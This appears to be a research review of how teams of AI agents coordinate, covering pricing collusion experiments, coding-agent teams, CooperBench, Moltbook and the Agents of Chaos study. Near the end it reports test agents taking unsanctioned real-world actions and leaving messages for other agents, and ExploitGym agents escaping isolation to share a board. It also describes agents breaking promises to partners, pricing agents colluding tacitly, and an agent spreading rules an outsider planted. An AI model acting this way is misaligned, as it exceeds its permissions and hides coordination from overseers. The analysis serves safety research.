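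The results for groups of three were clearer. Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error better than in shuffled data only when the agents were given the theory-of-mind prompt. The third agent added almost nothing beyond the best pair, so the agents seem to have been aligned in pairs rather than in a more complex pattern. This did not make the groups significantly more successful. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, though groups with more of both tended to do better.

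Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table gives the share of groups that hit the target and the share in which agents differed reliably in how high they guessed or in how their guesses changed over time. Each cell lists the results for the plain, persona and theory-of-mind prompts, in that order.

| Model | Groups that hit the target | Groups with reliable differences between agents |
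|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 86%, 92%, 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 68%, 77%, 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 64%, 77%, 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | 89%, 94%, 97% |

Differences between agents are not enough to establish a division of work. With the smallest model, agents differed reliably in at least 80% of groups, but most groups still swung between too high and too low until the game ended, because the agents' differences did not combine to solve the problem.

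Qwen3 agents also sometimes reasoned in circles about how 8 could be too low and 9 too high, because they overlooked the possibility that other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl addressed this by telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

It made no detectable difference which personas a group received. Personas may help simply by telling the copies apart, as identification numbers would.

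In some transcripts, agents reason about the rest of the group. One expected that clever companions would "flank me with 8 and 10". But it had been prompted to reason this way, and Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from the measures, since synergy also arises among simple learning programs. Agents in the game always influence one another, because every guess affects the feedback they all receive. The theory-of-mind groups add qualified support for the claim that agents divided the work. The experiment can't test for sacrifice, because hitting the target is a success for every agent, nor does it show whether any agent would help to rescue a common plan.

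These measures would be hard to apply to long tool-using runs, in which agents search, edit files and write messages instead of naming one number per round. The idea behind the shuffles is easier to apply. If an agent seems to be answering another's message, an investigator can check whether its action fits that message better than it fits messages from a separate group working on the same task. If it fits both equally well, the shared task alone may explain the fit.

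### High prices without an agreement

The agents in the naming and guessing games had the same interests, but in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the agents competed. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 periods, each instructed to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. Each saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits. They could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was a computer program.

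On the scale Fish and colleagues used, the competitive price was 1.47. At that price, neither firm can gain by changing only its own price. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. The experimenters ran each of two prompts 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. With the prompt that repeated the importance of profit, the firms earned close to monopoly profits. With the other, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, the average price was about 1.69.

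Fish and colleagues have evidence that the two copies responded to each other's prices, though not strongly, and did not charge high prices just because each was inclined to. Agents with the profit prompt charged less when they faced an agent with the undercutting prompt than when they faced another agent like themselves. When two agents with the profit prompt competed, a rival's price cut of 1.00 was associated with a price about 0.10 lower in the next period, and part of that reduction persisted. With the undercutting prompt, the reduction was only about 0.02.

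#### Later results with newer models

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, still well above the competitive level.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that the effect depends on how many agents compete, how they value future profit, and how much they can see of past prices. In their experiments with DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, two agents told to value long-term profit kept prices about 22% above the competitive level. The excess fell to 10% when one of them valued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to past prices. With three agents that valued long-term profit, the excess was 36%, but with five it was 3%.

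A difference in model size did not have this effect. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices stayed 21% above the competitive level. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, which resembles Tomasello's account of roles in the chimpanzee hunt.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheaper seller takes every customer. Agents that saw raw price histories and set one price per period could keep prices high when they competed with copies of themselves. Agents that saw only summaries of their own past results, and set a price range for the program to draw from over many periods, moved towards the competitive price. Knowing the model and prompt is therefore not enough to predict whether pricing agents will coordinate.

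#### Testing the agents' written plans

At the end of each period, the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment wrote down plans and insights, which the program included in their next prompt. Of 88,419 sentences from these plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and an automated comparison classed 221 of those as closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. This suggests that the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war, but a model could write such sentences without their affecting the price it sets.

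To find out, the experimenters used a method they call implantation:

1. They reset a finished run to the moment before one of its early periods.
2. They replaced one agent's plan with a sentence from another run, such as a warning that drastic price cuts could start a price war, and erased its insights.
3. They let the model set the price again and compared it with the original price.

In 3,024 such trials, warnings about price wars raised prices by an average of 0.039. In another 4,032 trials, sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The experimenters had erased the insights in both sets of trials, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

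The plans were therefore among the causes of the agents' behaviour. Their effect was modest compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and only about one sentence in 370 mentioned price wars. Moreover, inserting a sentence can change an agent's behaviour even if that sentence does not accurately explain why the agent behaved as it did before.

The pricing experiments support the claim of influence. An agent that avoids a price war by not undercutting its rival serves its own long-run profit, as instructed, even though it may appear to be making a sacrifice. Each seller could also keep prices high for its own reasons, without a joint plan.

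The experiment by Fish and colleagues is the closest of these to a long tool-using run, because it lasted 300 periods and its agents carried notes from one period to the next. But the agents faced the same decision each time and could see exactly what their rival had done, which agents working on a large software project seldom can. Implantation could be used on longer runs if the operator has saved everything the agent depended on, but this is difficult when the agent was using a shared service while others were changing it.

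### Failing to pool what the group knows

Agents that can talk freely may still fail to use what their group knows. Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study this problem in people. In these tasks, the best choice becomes clear only when group members combine facts that each holds privately.

Suppose four agents must choose between two sites for a clinic. All of them know the same two advantages of the eastern site, and each also knows a different advantage of the western site. If the advantages are equally important, each agent's own information favors the eastern site by two to one, but their combined information favors the western site by four to two. They will choose correctly if each shares its private fact and the group considers all four, but if they only compare their initial preferences, they will immediately agree on the wrong site.

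Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 such tasks called HiddenBench. They adapted five from experiments in which human groups had reliably struggled, and made sure that identifying the correct choice required combining the separate facts. According to the summary in *Consilience* (2026), a later paper on controlling communication between agents, they tested 15 models from four families. Groups often settled on a wrong answer even though their members together had enough information to find the right one. Larger models and models that reasoned better on their own did not reliably do better.

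Human groups have the same weakness. *Consilience* cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups spent much more time discussing facts all their members knew than facts only one member knew. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

A wrong consensus of this kind is evidence that the agents acted alike, and the facts they all received are an obvious common cause. The agents may also have influenced one another during the discussion, but agreement alone does not show this, because they could have started with the same preference. An exchange of messages also does not show that the group combined its knowledge. An observer would need to check whether each private fact came up and whether it changed any agent's decision.

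The failures might be less common in long tool-using runs, because an agent that hears a claim about software can often test it, which a group discussing clinic sites cannot do. But HiddenBench gave each agent a short, relevant clue, while an agent deep into a long run may have the crucial fact in thousands of lines of output and no sign that another agent needs it.

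## Sanctioned teams: what working together gains and costs

Software companies have let teams of agents work for days or weeks on a single large program. The companies' accounts are useful because the tasks are long and realistic and the agents can run the code to check one another's work. But finding out whether a team did better than a single agent requires running both with the same amount of computing.

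### Sixteen agents and one compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini (2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions for a processor. The agents started from scratch and had no internet access.

Each agent worked in its own container on its own copy of the code. A central copy, managed by the version-control program git, connected them:

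1. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a folder of current tasks. The file's name identified the task, such as handling "if" statements.
2. If two agents claimed the same task, git's synchronisation forced the second to pick another.
3. The agent did the work, merged in whatever changes the others had made in the meantime, uploaded the result and deleted its claim.
4. The surrounding program then started a new session in a fresh container, and that session chose the next task.

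Carlini gave the agents no way to message each other and no coordinator. Each new session began without memory of the project, so he told the agents to keep detailed progress notes. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. Agents frequently made conflicting changes to the same code, but according to Carlini they could resolve these conflicts themselves.

He also had to make the copies differ. Running every test took hours, so the test program had a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each copy got the same sample every time, so it could notice when it had broken something, but the samples differed between copies, so the group still covered everything.

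When an agent left a task alone because another agent had claimed it, it was adjusting to what the other had announced. The agents therefore did more than influence one another, and they largely divided the work themselves. But Carlini set up the claiming procedure and assigned some of the work. For instance, he put one agent in charge of removing duplicate code and another in charge of documentation.

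The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler has 100,000 lines, passes 99% of most standard test suites and can build a working version of Linux for three families of processors. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, known for the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

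The compiler still relies on GCC, an established compiler, to compile the code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini had to add stricter automatic checks.

### When every agent met the same bug

Early on, the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could work on a different one. When few failures remained, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program. They then moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is effectively one giant task. Sixteen agents were no more useful there than one, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

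The task itself led the agents to the same bug, which any programmer who tried to compile the kernel would have run into. The agents were copies of one model, but that isn't needed to explain what happened. Claiming tasks did not solve the problem, because a claim only helps if the second agent has something else to do.

Carlini's solution was to change the test. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, chosen at random, and only the remainder with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the remaining files were not to blame. If it failed, the agent could switch some of them to GCC and try again. With 64 suspect files and one culprit, halving the set each time would find it in six steps. Each agent now had its own set of files and so tended to find its own bugs. (Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and those needed a further search.)

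The agents were good at dividing a list of tasks among themselves, but when only one task was left, a human found a way to split it.

### From equal agents to planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had much more trouble with locks. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes a first design in which equal agents recorded their tasks in a shared file and used locks to avoid claiming the same one. Some agents held a lock too long or never released it. Others failed while holding one, or changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

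Carlini's system for claiming tasks may have worked better because each claim was a separate file, whereas Cursor's agents apparently had to queue for a single shared file. But the two companies also used different models on different programs, so this is a guess.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The project went for long periods without progress. Lin calls the agents "risk-averse", which describes their behavior but doesn't explain it. Carlini's agents also tended to take the next most obvious problem, but they still produced a compiler, perhaps because his tests broke the job into small failures whose fixes added up to a finished program.

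In Cursor's third design, the agents had different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Workers each completed one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of every cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that checked and combined the other agents' work, but removed it because it delayed them.

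With this design, hundreds of agents spent almost a week writing a web browser of more than a million lines. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works", as Goldman reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents* (2026). Cursor reached this team size by having planners divide the work, much as a human operator might have done, so the workers had to coordinate very little. The team's size is therefore poor evidence of how well agents coordinate as equals.

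Both accounts come from companies that sell coding agents, and neither includes a control. Carlini doesn't report what a single agent would have produced for $20,000. Cursor tried its designs one after another, so other changes could explain some of the improvement. Lin thinks the wording of the prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them.

### What a team should be compared with

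The need for a control is clearest in Anthropic's description of a system it built to answer questions by searching the web. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 hands out parts of a question to subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One question was who sat on the boards of all the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list of companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched through it slowly and failed.

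Anthropic's own explanation for this result was that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use accounted for 80% of the variance in performance. A team that uses many more tokens than one agent would probably do better even if its members gained nothing from working together.

To separate these effects, an experimenter needs a compute-matched baseline, which is either a single agent or several unconnected agents with the same total computing budget as the team. Comparing the team with the single agent shows whether splitting the budget helped, and comparing it with the unconnected agents shows whether contact between the team's members helped beyond the benefit of extra attempts.

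Suppose one agent solves 30% of a set of tasks and a team of four solves 60%. If four agents worked separately and their chances of success were independent, they would produce at least one correct answer on about 76% of the tasks (1 − 0.7⁴). If a scorer could pick out the correct answer, the separate agents would then beat the team. But copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, so the true figure would be lower, and the experimenter has to measure it.

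Anthropic's figure does not measure how its system would compare with such a baseline. A single agent can't always make good use of more tokens, because a model can take in only so much text at once and a long search fills that space. Using several agents with separate contexts may be the only practical way to use the extra tokens. That would be an advantage of having a team, but it would not require the subagents to respond to one another.

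### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with groups of agents, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tested 260 combinations of model, task set and design. The group designs included unconnected agents whose answers the system simply joined together, a team with a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, a team of equals that debated, and a mixture of the last two.

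The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each task set and how much higher or lower two of the group designs scored relative to that rate.

| Task set | Single agent | Unconnected agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
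| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows news about its regulators and a third looks at its operations. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team of three assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, leaving only the third to do necessary work.

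Most of the gain on the financial tasks came without coordination. Success rose from 35% with a single agent to about 55% with several agents that had no contact, and adding a coordinator raised it to 63%. But teams with a coordinator did better than unconnected agents on five of the six task sets, even though they clearly beat a single agent on only one. In the planning tasks, for instance, the coordinator recovered some of what the group had lost by splitting the budget.

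This comparison probably overstates the coordinator's advantage. The system joined the unconnected agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so a better way of choosing among them might have narrowed the gap.

Kim and colleagues found that using a team helped less when a single agent already did well, and tended to hurt once the single agent's success rate passed about 45%. Of their findings, this one held up best under their statistical checks. If it holds more generally, a team that helps today may stop helping on the same tasks once models improve. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems* also says that most developers don't need such systems.

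#### How errors spread

In the study, unconnected agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. Amplification here is an estimate, based on the transcripts, of how much extra work errors caused, so the first figure does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Unconnected groups failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The amplification figure also did not help to predict a team's success once Kim and colleagues had accounted for their other measures.

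The evidence that coordinators catch certain mistakes is better. The rate of overlooking something already established was 16% to 25% for single agents and 8% for teams with a coordinator. But more contact between agents brings new errors. Misread messages, conflicts over tasks and similar failures occurred at a rate of 1.8% in teams with a coordinator and 12.4% when agents also talked to each other.

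The study has two weaknesses. Its trials averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, far fewer than the compiler project used. Also, although Kim and colleagues say they matched the budgets, they describe teams as using 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. If teams did use more, their losses look worse, and even less of their gains can be credited to coordination.

### Two coding agents against one

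*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination more directly. In each of its 652 tasks, based on real open-source software, two agents had to add different features to the same program. The features were compatible, but both usually required changes to the same or closely connected code. Each agent saw only its own assignment and its own copy of the program, but could message its partner at any time. The experimenters then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features.

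Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often. Limited computing probably doesn't explain the difference, since each agent in a pair could take up to 100 actions and raising that limit did not help.

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, and these reduced conflicting edits. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of pairs made conflicting edits, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But the ability to send messages did not significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues attribute this to agents agreeing on where to edit but neglecting what the code should do. One pair divided the lines of a file between them but never discussed the values that their two features had to share.

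The experimenters also read 50 failed runs to find out what had gone wrong:

- In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26%, communication broke down, for instance because an agent didn't answer a direct question.

The broken promises are relevant to whether the agents shared an intention. In one run, an agent told its partner that it would add a check at lines 100 to 104, and later reported that it had finished. The partner relied on this, but the check was missing from the merged code. On Bratman's account, an intention has to guide what the agent does later. The stated plan did not do so here, although someone reading only the messages would have seen an apparent joint plan.

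Some pairs did better. They confirmed with each other who would do what, or one agent set out complete alternatives and the other picked one. Khatua and colleagues rarely saw this behaviour, and when they did, it was mostly in successful runs, so the agents could coordinate but did not do it reliably.

Part of the gap between pairs and single agents comes from the test's design. A single agent can see all of its own changes, but members of a pair could not see each other's code. CooperBench therefore measures how well agents coordinate by messages alone, and teams that share their files may do better. The compiler agents, for example, could download one another's work and test the combined program, which would have exposed a missing check.

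In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this decline would be expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that larger groups also coordinated less well.

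### Whether the older failures persist

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure and groups them under poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results. They include repeating a finished step, departing from the task's instructions, failing to ask for clarification and ignoring what another agent has said. The people who labelled the transcripts agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

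Only the misalignment failures require more than one agent. An agent working alone can also misread its instructions or submit an answer without checking it, so the list describes how teams fail but doesn't establish that teamwork caused the failures. The systems studied also ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are several generations old.

More recent work has found many of the same failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case study from May 2026 in which agents criticised one another's estimates until the correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents working in sequence passed along weak evidence, and because none of them checked it, the group ended up with a confident estimate.

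*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at teams whose members each hold private information, and compares their failures with those listed by Cemri and colleagues. Agents in these teams still ignored one another's input, and failing to ask for clarification was a more serious problem. Three of the older failures, including the loss of a shared conversation history, did not arise because the teams had no shared history. Agents also failed in new ways, such as never discovering that another agent had a useful ability.

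Lists like these can show that a failure still occurs, but not whether it has become rarer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, draws only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer. The same failures might also be common in discussions that ended in a correct one.

Larger groups also still have drawbacks. In tests on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight, and more as groups grew beyond that. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents performed best with seven members. Cursor's hundreds of workers don't contradict these results, since they hardly interacted.

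Some of the most specific evidence on current models comes from the shared-memory experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra agents could still overwrite each other's results, much as the compiler agents had done with each other's fixes. They also hardly ever exchanged results unless instructed to check the store again.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, published experiments on groups of agents in August 2026. According to a summary in ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*, the team ran them because individual agents were improving rapidly while the behaviour of groups remained poorly understood. The kinds of failure that researchers first described in earlier models clearly persist in newer ones. Finding out whether teams now perform as well as single agents would require repeating a test like CooperBench with current models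 and giving the single agent the same total budget as the team.

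## Observation of agents in open environments

In the trials described so far, someone chose the agents, set their task and decided when to stop them. Agents on the open internet may run for weeks among thousands of others with different owners, and they do things that no experimenter thought to test. Observers have little of an experimenter's control. They usually can't rerun events without a particular agent, and they may not know what an agent's owner told it to do, or even whether an agent wrote the text under its name.

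### Moltbook and its hidden authors

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model tools, stored memory and a schedule. A feature called the heartbeat activates the agent at intervals, and Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits. On each visit, the agent reads new posts, decides whether to write something, and becomes inactive again.

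*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. Agents seemed to found a religion called Crustafarianism, publish manifestos against humanity and develop a secret language. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises early studies that reported other collective behaviour, including "coordinated swarm behavior" and a shift towards the kinds of post that earned upvotes.

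People could have produced such posts in several ways. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, and that the site had left its database open. The news site 404 Media reported that this flaw let people post as any agent. An owner could also tell an agent what to post, or write a personality file that made certain topics likely. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes agents configured this way as more like "a programmable persona than an independent actor". Moltbook's own instructions also suggested topics, such as something the agent had helped its human with that day.

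Agents can act alike because the same person instructed them, and an observer can easily miss this. If one owner tells 50 agents to praise the same religion, they will look like a religious community even if none of them has read another's posts.

### What posting times reveal

Li tried to separate agents that followed their schedules from agents that people had prompted. Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours has a value near 0. An agent whose owner asks for three posts in one evening and nothing more until the weekend has a value above 1. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as ambiguous.

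By this measure, 15.3% of the classified accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were ambiguous. Li could classify only accounts with at least five posts, which were 9,838 of the 55,932 that posted in the first two weeks. The autonomous group was thus about 1,500 accounts, and the method leaves more than four-fifths of the accounts that posted unclassified.

Timing alone is also not enough to justify the labels. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and, with no human involvement, posts at random on a fraction p of its visits. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p). If the agent posts on half of its visits, the coefficient is 0.71, which Li would classify as ambiguous. The agent would count as autonomous only if it posted on more than three-quarters of its visits.

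A security breach took Moltbook offline from 31 January to 3 February, which may have distorted the results further. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the times given in the study are about 68 hours apart. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours because of the outage would have a coefficient of about 1.9 and so would count as human-influenced. Li describes excluding gaps of less than a second but does not mention excluding the outage.

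Regular posting does not rule out human influence either, since an owner can schedule prompts. The accounts that Li called autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, nearly twice the six posts they would make by visiting every four hours and posting once per visit. Some of them were probably following schedules their owners had set.

Li had no sample of accounts with known operators to test the method on, and neither promotional wording nor the owners' profiles matched the timing categories. The main check was the outage, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as evidence that human-operated accounts came back first. But Li also attributes the high share of regular accounts over the first few days to scheduled agents resuming before their owners did. These explanations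 conflict, and the long gap alone could have made returning accounts look irregular.

Very short gaps between comments are better evidence of automation. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, points to an account that posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, too fast for a person to type. Such timing rules out typing by hand. Lewis argues that it also rules out human puppeteering, but an owner could still have told the agent what to comment on.

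Li's percentages are therefore better read as describing posting rhythms than as measuring human influence. They are still a good reason not to credit a Moltbook post to an agent's own initiative without further evidence. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a later study of the site, did not verify that the accounts were non-human, so it limits its findings to text that looks agent-like.

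### Viral themes and a flood of comments

To look for the origins of six themes that had attracted attention, Li also found the earliest post or comment containing keywords for each. The first accounts to mention consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency had irregular timing. The first to post against humanity was ambiguous, and Li could not classify the first to mention a secret language or "my human". None of these accounts was clearly autonomous.

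This evidence is weaker than it appears. Only 15.3% of classified accounts counted as autonomous, so four accounts drawn at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Keywords are also a rough guide to where an idea came from. For example, the earliest match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

All six themes became rarer after the outage. Posts against humanity fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total, and Li infers that they had depended on human effort. But mentions of "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's own suggestions, also fell by about three-quarters, so the themes may just have lost popularity. It is plausible that people started the religion, but Li's data do not establish it.

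The case for hidden human control is stronger for a surge in comments on 5 February. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost all of them that day, which made up 32.4% of the comments Li had collected by then. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. A reader of those threads would have seen the same agents repeatedly commenting together.

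Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with a script. The comments varied more than those of typical accounts, which Li acknowledges could mean several operators or one operator using varied prompts. In either case, a script working through the same list of posts would explain the timing without any agent having responded to another.

### How much the agents responded to one another

Moltbook's agents rarely formed lasting connections. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks, according to Li. (Lewis cites 4.1%, from a different dataset collected by Yunbei Zhang and colleagues.) Agents made 85.9% of their first contacts by commenting on new posts with few upvotes.

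*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that interacting did not make agents' posts more alike, that feedback did little to change what they wrote, and that no agent had lasting influence. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports that agents shifted towards popular content.

Agents on Moltbook commonly replied to posts, and in that minimal sense they influenced one another. But they had different owners and no shared task, which gave them little reason to cooperate. Their indifference to one another does not predict how copies of one model will behave when all are trying to pass the same test.

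### Six agents with known owners

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) knew much more about who was prompting whom. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to find weaknesses in six OpenClaw agents that could use email, files and the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. People initiated most of the agents' actions. The researchers were looking for examples of what could go wrong, so their cases don't show how often such failures occur.

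Even in this small group, the researchers at first misread one exchange. Two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their alarmed owner shut one of them down. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going.

The researchers later created such a loop on purpose by telling two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days, and the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. This is less surprising given that the researchers had opened the conversation with a question about agent coordination.

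In another case, a person asked one agent, Doug, to teach another, Mira, how to download research papers. Doug's first method failed because Mira's machine had a different setup. Mira reported what had gone wrong, and Doug suggested another address, which worked. This was coordination, since each agent adjusted to what the other had found, but Doug was helping at a person's request.

One episode comes closer to unprompted help. After their owner reminded them to check their email, Doug and Mira each posted a summary of recent activity in a shared channel. The same researcher had asked both agents to move a file, and Doug had refused while Mira had complied. Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying. Nobody had asked Doug for the warning, though giving it took little effort. Mira only promised to stop, and agents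 in CooperBench often failed to do what they had told their partners they would do. Testing whether the warning changed Mira's behaviour would require another request of the same kind.

Agents could also spread bad advice. An outsider persuaded Ash to adopt rules stored in a document that the outsider could edit. Ash then sent the link to another agent and explained the rules, although the document contained no instruction to do so and no one on Discord had told it to.

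Agreement between agents could also be misleading. Doug and Mira both rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner, and each treated the other's verdict as support. But both had checked the claim by asking the owner's usual Discord account, which the email said an impostor had taken over. Mira's agreement added little to Doug's judgement because both relied on the same source.

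### Messages left during a cybersecurity test

The *Incident Report* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026 covers 122 test runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. As part of these actions, one agent posted public messages in July on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left accounts and other materials with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used these.

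Hidden human authorship is much less of a concern here than on Moltbook because AISI had transcripts of the runs. The later agents' use of the materials supports the claim that one agent influenced others. The behavior AISI describes is stigmergy, although AISI calls it collaboration, and the influence runs only from the earlier agent to the later ones.

Wijk and colleagues cite the case as an example of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. It is independent of the July incident at OpenAI in several ways. AISI discovered it on its own systems through security monitoring. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In describing the messages, AISI does not name the model that left them, though Mythos 5 is the more likely source.

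The AISI case makes it less likely that leaving messages for other agents is peculiar to one company's models or systems. It is not a replication of the OpenAI incident, because nobody recreated the conditions. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents. The AISI case also involved far less contact between agents, so it cannot confirm what Wijk and colleagues found about recruitment or risk-taking in a large group.

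The two cases may also share causes. Both arose in cybersecurity tests with many attempts at the same challenge. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, which may have encouraged it to look for help elsewhere. However, agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Press coverage such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* draws on AISI's report, so it is not a separate observation. AISI plans to have METR review the incident. That review would be independent of AISI but not of the investigators who drew the comparison, because METR staff helped write the report on the OpenAI agents.

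## Case report: the agents that shared a message board in July 2026

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own sandbox and a target program on a separate machine. To pass, the agent had to break into the target, retrieve a piece of data called the flag and submit it. Each agent was told which flaw it had to use and that any other approach would fail. Budgets varied, and many agents ran for several days.

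Most of the agents that later found one another ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI describes the two models as similar in scale. It trained the research model for abilities including persistence and collaboration between agents.

### Stuck agents and earlier boards

Many of the tasks had no solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI reports that no model has produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, which is only 22%. Either the developers' estimate is too high, or some of the answers OpenAI counted as correct used unintended approaches.

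These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the longer it let them work. An agent with a solvable task could finish and submit, but one with an impossible task and days of budget left kept looking for another way to pass. This often led it to the package store, where it could see traces of other agents' downloads.

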